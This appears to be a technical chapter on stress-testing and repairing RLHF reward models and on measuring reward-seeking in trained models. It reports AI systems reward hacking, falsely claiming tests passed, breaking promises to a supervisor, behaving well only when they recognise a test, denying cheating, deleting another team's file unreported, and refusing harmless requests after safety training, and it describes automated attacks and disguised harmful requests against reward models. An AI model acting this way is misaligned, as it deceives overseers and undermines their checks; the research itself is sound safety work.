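The developer first lists the behaviours that the reward should penalise. For a general assistant, these might be making false claims, padding, refusing needlessly, claiming to have done work it has not done, and flattery, which human raters sometimes favour. For each behaviour, the developer collects about 100 prompts where it could plausibly occur and writes a good response to each. The developer then writes a second version of each response that adds the behaviour and changes as little else as possible. Other people judge which version is better, without knowing which one contains the added behaviour. The developer then scores both versions with the reward function and counts how often the version judged worse gets the higher score.

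Suppose a user asks a coding assistant that cannot run code to fix a function and check that the tests pass. The good response gives the corrected function and admits that the tests still need running, while the bad one gives the same function and claims that all the tests passed. If the reward model scores the good response 1.2 and the bad one 1.9, the 0.7-point gap means it predicts that a labeller would choose the bad one 67% of the time. That prediction could be right, because a labeller who sees only the two responses cannot tell that the claim is false. The pair should therefore include whatever record of the assistant's actions the reward function will receive in training.

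Each pair also needs a counterpart in which the behaviour is appropriate. If the record shows that the assistant ran the tests and they passed, the response that reports this should score higher. A reward model that penalised every mention of passing tests would score the original pair correctly but get the counterpart wrong. Refusals also need both kinds of pair, because they are right for some requests and needless for others.

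Here are invented results for 100 pairs that test padding, with three people judging each pair:

| | Most people prefer the plain version | Most people prefer the padded version |
|---|---|---|
| Plain version scores higher | 48 | 5 |
| Padded version scores higher | 32 | 15 |

People preferred the plain version in 80 of the 100 pairs, and the reward model scored the padded version higher in 32 of those 80, a failure rate of 40% with a standard error of about 5 points. The failure rate excludes the 20 pairs in which people preferred the padded version, because the extra text may have been useful. A developer who looked only at the reward model's scores would see the padded version win 47 times out of 100 and might conclude that padding made no difference.

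Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran tests of this kind for length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite a response to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. For each feature, they collected human judgements on 100 pairs.

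The tested reward models chose the version with lists 89.5% of the time, but people usually liked the lists too, and the models disagreed with the majority of people on only about 15% of those pairs. On jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs. The test therefore needs human judgements to show which preferences are wrong, because a strong preference for a feature is not a failure by itself.

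### Early tests on summaries

Stiennon and colleagues built several tests like these for their summarisation reward models. In one, labellers made small edits to improve a summary, and other labellers compared the two versions without knowing which had been edited. These labellers chose the improved version 84.1% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher 82.8% of the time. In another test, the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that it attributed actions to the wrong person. The reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time.

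The reward model did much worse when an improvement made the summary shorter. It scored the shorter, better version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people chose it 76.4% of the time. The paper's appendix, where the figures differ slightly, also covers edits that made the summary longer. On those, the reward model was right 89.2% of the time, about the same as people at 88.6%. Judging from the averages, only about a quarter of the edits shortened the summary, so the model's overall score was close to the human one despite a gap of 10 points or more on shorter summaries. A developer should therefore report separate failure rates for improvements that add text and improvements that remove it.

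The human results are a useful but imperfect baseline, because people also chose the improved version less often when it was shorter. They may share some of the reward model's preference for length, or the edits that shortened summaries may have improved them less clearly.

Using a larger reward model fixed some failures and made others worse. The 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred summaries with a needless "What should I do?" added, but the larger model scored the original summary higher 74.5% of the time. However, when given a post's title and the same title repeated twice, the smaller model scored the single title higher 84.6% of the time and the larger one only 58.4%. After changing a reward model, developers should repeat every test, including those the old model passed.

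Newer reward models still have trouble with pairs of this kind. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the leader on RewardBench 2. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers to questions with known solutions. All five models tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Training a policy against any of these models would encourage it to sound certain whether or not it was right.

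### Searching with the reward model's own scores

Handwritten pairs cover only the behaviours that someone thought of. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduced REFORM, an automated method that uses the reward model's scores to guide a language model towards responses that the reward model scores wrongly.

To find bad responses that score too high, they first train a language model on human comparisons with the labels reversed, so that it tends to write bad responses. At each step of writing, they take this model's five most probable next tokens (words or parts of words), add each to the response so far, and score the result with the reward model. They keep the token $t$ with the highest value of

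$$r(x, y_{<i}, t) + \alpha \log \pi^-(t \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the response so far, $\pi^-$ is the model trained on reversed labels and $\alpha$ is a weight. The first term favours tokens that raise the reward, and the second favours tokens that the language model considers likely, which keeps the text readable.

For example, suppose one token has a probability of 40% and would bring the reward to 1.0, while another has a probability of 2% and would bring it to 1.3. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the values are about 0.82 and 0.52, so the method picks the likelier token. With $\alpha$ at 0.05, they are about 0.95 and 1.10, and it picks the one with the higher reward. The reward model was trained on complete responses, so its scores for unfinished ones are only a rough guide.

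To find good responses that score too low, REFORM uses a language model trained on the original labels and steers it towards low rewards. Prompting a language model to vary responses along a list of attributes found overrated bad responses about as well as REFORM did, but it mostly missed underrated good ones. Which good responses are underrated depends on the particular reward model, so they are hard to find without using that model's scores.

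Pathmanathan and Huang ran the search on the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier work had found that such pairs strongly influence the reward model. They kept a new bad response only if it scored above the original good one, and a new good response only if it scored below the original bad one. They then added the corrected pairs to the training data and trained a new reward model from scratch. For one dataset, this increased the training data from 42,537 to 46,790 comparisons.

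They tested the new reward models on good responses that they had altered with padding or with harmful words that were capitalised, repeated or misspelled. On average, these changes reduced accuracy less than they had for the original reward models, though capitals were an exception. On unaltered responses, accuracy fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. With 512 test pairs in each dataset, the drops amount to 3 and 9 more errors, which could easily be due to chance. A language-model judge rated policies trained against the new reward models about as readable as before and somewhat less harmful.

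Mixing the new pairs with the old data was essential. Fine-tuning the existing reward model on the new pairs alone reduced its accuracy on the second dataset to 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

### Training a policy to attack the reward model

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, used reinforcement learning to train a policy whose only purpose is to fool a reward model. They standardised the scores of the target and a second reward model, then rewarded the attacking policy with

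$$r_{\text{target}} - \lambda\, r_{\text{second}}.$$

The attacker earns this reward only if the target scores its response above the ordinary policy's average for that prompt. Otherwise it receives a large penalty. The researchers tried values of $\lambda$ from 8 to 12, so a low score from the second model greatly increases the reward. With $\lambda$ at 10, a response that scores 1.5 with the target and −2 with the second model earns 21.5, while one that scores 1.5 with both earns −13.5. The attacker therefore learns to write responses that score above average with the target but low with the second model.

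Bukharin and colleagues attacked three of the leading open reward models of the time. Four people compared the attacker's responses with ordinary ones, without knowing which method had produced them. They confirmed that the attack had worked in 100% of pairs for a reward model with 27 billion parameters, 83% for one with 70 billion and 79% for one with 340 billion. The 27-billion model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the 70-billion model tolerated gibberish in the middle of long answers, and the 340-billion model overrated text without punctuation. Attacks on one reward model rarely worked on another, so a developer cannot rely on a list of another model's failures.

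Language-model judges sometimes missed these failures. For the 70-billion-parameter reward model, Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of the attacks, while people confirmed 83%. The reward model was also built on a Llama model, so the two may share weaknesses. People should check at least a sample of what an automated search finds and what it rejects.

The researchers then added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary response as preferred and an attack as rejected, and trained a new reward model. They repeated the attack and retraining, and after two rounds the attack no longer worked. When they trained ordinary policies against the new reward model, quality kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional one. In a separate experiment with a gold model, peak quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was a slower decline. The process took 672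 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

Their results also show that disagreement between reward models was a good way to find bad responses far from the training data, but a poor way to rank ordinary ones. The correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.70 on the attacker's responses and −0.05 on ordinary responses.

### When the policy and reward model fail together

A weakness in the reward model is most dangerous when the policy already writes the bad response, because training will then reinforce it. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) developed a search for these cases in *ARES*. A language model combines a topic, a persona, a goal and a persuasive tactic into a request for harmful help disguised as legitimate work. It also writes a harmful and a safe response to each request. The researchers give the request to the policy, have a judge rate the policy's answer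 for harm, and check how the reward model scores the responses. Combinations that expose a failure become more likely in later attempts.

The result determines what to repair:

| Policy's answer | Reward model's error | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Overrates the prepared harmful response | Reward model |
| Harmful | None, since it scores the answer low | Policy |
| Harmful | Scores the policy's answer high | Both |

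Liang and colleagues repair the reward model first, because they then use it to train the policy. They fine-tune the reward model on the failures, mixed with general helpfulness data and harmless requests that a model should answer. Then they train the policy on the prompts that produced harmful answers and similar general data.

In their main experiment, the policy had 1.7 billion parameters and the reward model 4 billion. The share of safe answers on HarmBench, a test with harmful requests, rose from 75% to 95%. Repairing both models with a standard safety dataset of 10,800 comparisons raised it to 88%. The share reached 86% when the researchers repaired only the policy, using 3,000 prompts from their search, and 91% when they repaired both models with 2,000 examples. This suggests that correcting the reward model helped, although the researchers did not design these two experiments as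 a direct comparison.

After the repair, the policy wrongly refused 10% of harmless requests, up from 7%, and the reward model's accuracy at recognising when a policy should answer fell from 95.2% to 93.4%. Without the examples of harmless requests, the policy wrongly refused 19% but scored higher on one of the safety tests, so a developer who measured only harmful answers would have chosen this worse version.

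The evidence for the safety gains depends heavily on language-model judges. Three security researchers reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with all of the "safe" verdicts and 96% of the "unsafe" ones. That is reassuring, but a judge with the same instructions also graded the final policies, so both the search and the final evaluation will miss any kind of harm the judge overlooks.

### Failures that no policy would write

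An automated search can find responses so strange that ordinary training would never produce them. Bukharin and colleagues also tried a more natural approach, training ordinary policies for three times as long as was best for quality. People confirmed a failure in only 18–24% of the pairs from these policies. In tests with a gold model, many of the over-trained policy's responses were still good, with quirks such as too much formatting, while the search produced gibberish. Correcting the failures found by the search still made ordinary training more stable, but they are a poor guide to which failures users would see first.

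A plausibility filter can help, and REFORM has two: the limit of five candidate tokens and the term that favours likely text. When Pathmanathan and Huang raised the limit to ten or more, they found more overrated bad responses, but the text became less readable. Even with a limit of five, some examples are odd. In one, a refusal full of random capitals and misspellings scored −1.2, while a response that complied with the harmful request scored 2.1. The refusal is the safer response, but few policies would write it that way.

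Training on such pairs could teach a reward model to tolerate messy writing. Pathmanathan and Huang argue that this does little harm because the KL penalty keeps the policy close to a model that writes cleanly. That is reasonable for a short run with a strong penalty, but less so as the policy moves further from that model.

A developer could also rank the failures by their probability under the starting policy and fix the most likely ones first. Discarding all the others would be a mistake, because optimisation can make rare responses common. Before optimisation, for example, the "pls halp" summaries would have looked like something no policy would write.

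### Repairs that cover only the failures found

Correcting one pattern may leave similar ones uncorrected. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on pairs in which the response with the exaggerated feature was always the rejected one. The models' average disagreement with people fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%, even though the test covered the same five features as the training. Bukharin and colleagues found that adding many more than 1,000 attacks made the resulting policies worse, probably because the attacks were too similar.

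Correcting a reward model's bias towards long answers can also create the opposite bias. Fein and colleagues compared wrong answers to school mathematics problems with two kinds of correct answer, one of ordinary length and one that averaged 477 words. An older reward model favoured the long answers. Several recent models, whose developers had chosen training data to remove that preference, were more likely to score a wrong answer above a correct one if the correct one was long. Tests for padding therefore need some pairs in which the longer response is better.

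The developer can test whether a repair generalises by holding out a whole family of failures. Suppose the search finds padding, flattery, false claims of completed work and needless refusals. The developer corrects the first three and tests the reward model on needless refusals, then repeats this with a different family left out each time. If failures in the omitted family fall from 40% to 38% while those in the others fall to 5%, the reward model has learned little beyond the particular patterns that were corrected. A random split of the examples would hide this, because every family would appear in both training and test data.

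Dividing failures into families requires some idea of their causes, and REFORM finds failures without explaining them. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose explanations. The model reads a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring response and describes behaviours that might account for the difference, without choosing from a preset list. The researchers test each behaviour by adding it to the lower-scoring response, which should raise that response's score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score.

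For one reward model, 48% of the trained model's proposals passed both checks, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's. More than half of the trained model's proposals therefore failed at least one check, so developers should test even plausible explanations before accepting them. When He and colleagues then added the suspect behaviours to rejected responses and fine-tuned the reward model on the resulting pairs, it became more robust on separate tests of reward hacking.

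Some families of failure may need a different kind of repair. Fein and colleagues reduced a reward model's biases about length, hedging and the order of answers by subtracting a single direction from its internal activations, but this method did not work on sycophancy. *HARVE* (2026) describes a related edit that removes several directions from a reward model's final layer without retraining. Across eight open reward models, it reduced the targeted failures more than fine-tuning did. The paper also reports that removing all the directions together worked better than removing only those for style or for a single category, which suggests that the families overlap inside the model. If so, success on a held-out family may partly reflect what it shares with the others.

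### After a search finds nothing

Liang and colleagues searched again after repairing both models, and the share of attempts that found a failure fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. They describe the remaining cases as more ambiguous and warn that eliminating them would probably make the policy refuse too much. The result applies only to attacks that their search can produce, which are single text requests built from a fixed set of components. It does not cover long conversations or tool use.

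Attacks failed after two rounds of Bukharin and colleagues' method, but this result has a similar limitation. The attacker searches for responses that one reward model scores high and another scores low, so it can miss errors that both models share. A developer who finds no successful attacks should try a method with different assumptions, such as handwritten pairs or a second reward model trained on comparisons made by different people.

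Even a thorough search can miss rare failures. Suppose people read 300 responses sampled from the policy and find none that the reward model badly overrates. If 1% of responses were failures, this would happen only about 5% of the time, so the rate is probably below 1%. But if the rate were one in 10,000, the sample would contain no failures 97% of the time. A training run that generates 600,000 responses would then include about 60 failures. Each would earn a high reward, and training would make similar responses more common.

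The developer should search again during and after policy training, starting from the latest policy instead of the original one. A response that was too unlikely to find at the start may now consist entirely of continuations that are among the five most probable at each step. If the new search finds serious failures, the developer can add them to the reward model's training data, retrain the reward model and resume policy training from a checkpoint saved before the behaviour became common. The developer should keep some of the failures out of the training data to test the next reward model.

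## Checks that enter training and models that reason about their graders

A method of checking stops being an independent test once its results affect the reward, just as a single failure case does once it is added to the training data. A check can also lose its independence without any change to the reward if the policy infers what its graders want and behaves well only in situations that look like grading.

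### A penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers find useful evidence of cheating by searching this text. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a benchmark in which the model's reasoning contained an explicit rationale in 72% of reward-hacking episodes.

A penalty for taking shortcuts can weaken this evidence if it also applies to the written reasoning. Someone who reads only the reasoning sees

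$$\text{observed rate} = \text{rate of shortcuts} \times \text{share mentioned}.$$

Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 20% of tasks and mentions the shortcut in 90% of those tasks, so the observed rate is 18%. If training halves the share it mentions, the observed rate falls to 9%, although the model takes as many shortcuts as before. Halving the number of shortcuts would also lower the observed rate to 9%. Training that penalizes the observed rate favors both changes equally, so it may produce either or both.

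Other measures have the same problem. If a developer adds a second reward model's score to the reward, training will raise that score by whatever route is easiest, so the increase will no longer be separate evidence of quality. Reusing a holdout to choose between checkpoints is a milder case. The developer may still want to train on the measure, since doing so can also improve behaviour, but will then need a different check to confirm the improvement. For shortcuts in coding, the developer could inspect the files the model changed instead of its explanation.

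### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

In *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), Meinke, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, two ideas that people often confuse. A model is reward-seeking when it reasons about what will earn a high reward and acts on that reasoning, whether or not the behaviour is bad.

In a well-known example of reward hacking, an agent in a boat-racing game circled to hit targets for points instead of finishing the race. The agent was not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of a grader. A model can also seek reward without hacking. For example, a coding model might notice that it could write a program that only appears to pass the tests, reason that a grader would probably catch this, and solve the problem properly. Every rater would rightly approve of that program. But the model behaved well because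 it expected cheating to be caught, so the program is weak evidence of what the model would do without a grader.

### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure this dependence. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and company style guides. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one style of Python code and users who prefer another. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. None of the documents showed a model acting on either preference.

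Both copies then did the same programming tasks, with no mention of these preferences in the prompts. If $f$ is one of the two styles, the measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = P(f \mid \text{grader wants } f) - P(f \mid \text{users want } f).$$

The gap is zero for a model that ignores both preferences and 100 points for one that always follows the grader's. The documents have to describe a grader whose preference conflicts with someone else's, because a model that had learned only the grader's preference might reasonably infer that users shared it.

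The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 without safety training. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints in all three comparisons. Gaps between the other parties changed much less. The growth was clear on short Python tasks but uneven elsewhere, and in one evaluation the gap between grader and users probably shrank.

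They also tested honesty. To finish a coding task, the model needed a tool that it first had to promise a supervisor not to use. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
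|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise about as often as the 87% in the table, so most of its gap comes from the copy that learned the grader rewards honesty. That copy kept its word 91% of the time, and testing it alone would not have shown that its honesty depended on a belief about the grader. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

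To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. For one style of code, the average grader gap rose from 33 points before that training to 86 after it in the first model, and from 2 to 15 in the second, which Redwood thought had absorbed the training less strongly. The method did less well on a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four evaluations. Changes in the gap are therefore easier to trust than its absolute size, which also depends on how convincing each set of documents is.

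The evidence that the gap grew comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks. Late checkpoints also recalled the documents more often in their reasoning, which could explain part of the increase. The gap still grew when the researchers counted only responses that recalled the preferences correctly, but very few of the early checkpoint's responses did.

### When the policy recognises a test

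The grader gap grew between the early and late checkpoints, but a simpler measure, how often the model reasoned about the grader, barely changed. In evaluations designed to elicit reward-seeking, both checkpoints did so in 30–32% of transcripts. Explicit remarks that a task looked like an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment evaluations over the same training run, according to an Apollo analysis reported by 钟 (2026) in *你的AI在干活还是在刷分？*, an article on a Chinese technology site.

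A model can also recognise a grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activations and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI has stated that its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them.

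Recognition undermines held-out evaluation even if the prompts are new and the raters make no mistakes. Suppose a policy behaves well 99% of the time when it recognises a test and 80% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 90% of the test prompts, its test score is

$$0.9 \times 99\% + 0.1 \times 80\% \approx 97\%.$$

If the model mistakes 5% of ordinary tasks for tests, it behaves well in about 81% of ordinary use. Collecting ten times as many test prompts would only give a more precise estimate of the 97% rate of good behaviour on tests. New raters would read the same good responses and correctly approve them. The gap between proxy and gold scores could also stay close to zero, since both judges would be scoring good responses. Over-optimisation is easier to detect in one respect, because the bad responses appear in the evaluation and a better judge can find them.

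New prompts help only if the policy is less likely to recognise them as tests. AIAIAI.FYI advises developers to make tool responses and data in test environments realistic, because inconsistencies can reveal that the environment is a test.

### What a low cheating rate can mean

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for leading models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

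OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each had 4.1%, Grok 4.7 had 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had 62.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

If each scenario ran five times, there were 125 runs per model, and 0.8% corresponds to one run. The true rate on such scenarios could be as high as about 4%, and repeating scenarios makes the estimate even less certain. Chance may therefore explain the difference between 0.8% and 4.1%, but it does not explain the difference between either figure and 50.9%.

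The simplest explanation for the best models' low cheating rates is that these models have learned not to cheat. The rates would also be low if the models recognised the scenarios as tests and behaved well only there, or if they cheated in ways the scenarios don't cover. A developer might also have trained its model on similar scenarios, which would make the test less independent. The high rates for other models show that the scenarios offer real opportunities to cheat and are not so obviously tests that every capable model behaves well. They don't show whether the models with low rates are more honest or better at spotting tests.

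These figures can't be compared directly with older ones. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on cybersecurity tests of five OpenAI and Anthropic models. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, 7.8%, according to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*. The institute's tasks and definition of cheating differ from Gray Swan's, so the gap between 14.1% and the 0.8% for OpenAI's models five months later doesn't show how much their behavior changed. For example, the institute counted searching the internet for existing solutions as cheating, and many of Gray Swan's scenarios may not give models the chance to do that. Measuring a trend would require running old and new models on the same scenarios.

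Asking the models whether they cheated is also unreliable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the models the institute tested would not admit to cheating.

### Keeping checks informative

A developer can keep some checks out of both training and model selection. Google's accident is direct evidence for this, though it concerns one kind of check in one training run. The method of teaching opposite beliefs to copies of a model may need the same protection. In a LessWrong discussion of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a commenter asked whether the method works partly because nobody yet uses it in training. Even when a check is kept out of training, a model may still recognize it as a test from what it has learned about tests in general.

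Varying the apparent grader addresses recognition more directly. If behaviour changes when only the grader's supposed preferences change, the policy is responding to the grader. An easy way to do this is to state the preferences in the prompt, which Højmark and colleagues tried. The method worked on a model they had instructed to favour a particular party, and it detected reward-seeking in both the early and late o3 checkpoints. But it did not reproduce the increase from the early to the late checkpoint seen in the fine-tuned copies. In several versions of the prompt, the early checkpoint had the larger gap. In five other prompt-based evaluations, each checkpoint scored higher twice and they tied once.

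The researchers think the late checkpoint more often recognised the stated conflict as a test. It was also less responsive to instructions in general, which would shrink its gap for an unrelated reason. A prompt that names the grader can therefore help find reward-seeking, but it can't show whether training has reduced it. Fine-tuning two copies is better for that, but it takes more resources, and a gap of zero may only mean that the copies didn't learn what the documents said.

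A third option is to compare test results with ordinary use. OpenAI monitors its models during internal use as well as in training and tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The comparison makes sense, but there is little evidence that it works, because OpenAI's use of monitoring does not show how much the monitoring catches. The developer should compare similar tasks and judge both sets by the record of what the model did. Distinguishing a 1% cheating rate in tests from a 3% rate in ordinary use would take about 760 tasks of each kind. Ordinary tasks often have no known answer, so reviewers may miss more cheating there, and finding equal rates would not prove that the model behaves the same way in both settings.

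Auditing checkpoints throughout training can reveal a problem before it shows in the policy's behaviour. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models against incomplete tests with known flaws and used a complete set of tests as the gold score. In their main run, the average share of incomplete tests that programs passed rose to 86%. The share of complete tests passed peaked at 49% near step 100, then fell to 12%.

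At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model the same finished programs and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the flawed tests would accept it, and why. Two language-model judges scored the answers. The model first got better at assessing correctness, then at predicting whether the tests would accept a program, and finally at explaining how a wrong program could pass. All three abilities improved before sustained cheating began. At some checkpoints, the model rarely cheated but scored high on these questions, and it later cheated often. The scores therefore helped forecast cheating that could not be predicted from the current cheating rate.

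The researchers also switched partway through training to rewarding the model based on the complete tests. The model largely stopped cheating, but its scores on the questions stayed high. When they brought the flawed tests back, cheating quickly returned. A developer who measured only the cheating rate under the complete tests would have thought the problem was solved.

These coding tasks had deliberately exploitable tests. A model with a high score is not necessarily misbehaving, because it can use the same knowledge to write programs that satisfy both the tests and the user. But the questions are easy to ask at every saved checkpoint, and a sharp rise in the score is a good reason to inspect the reward function before training continues.
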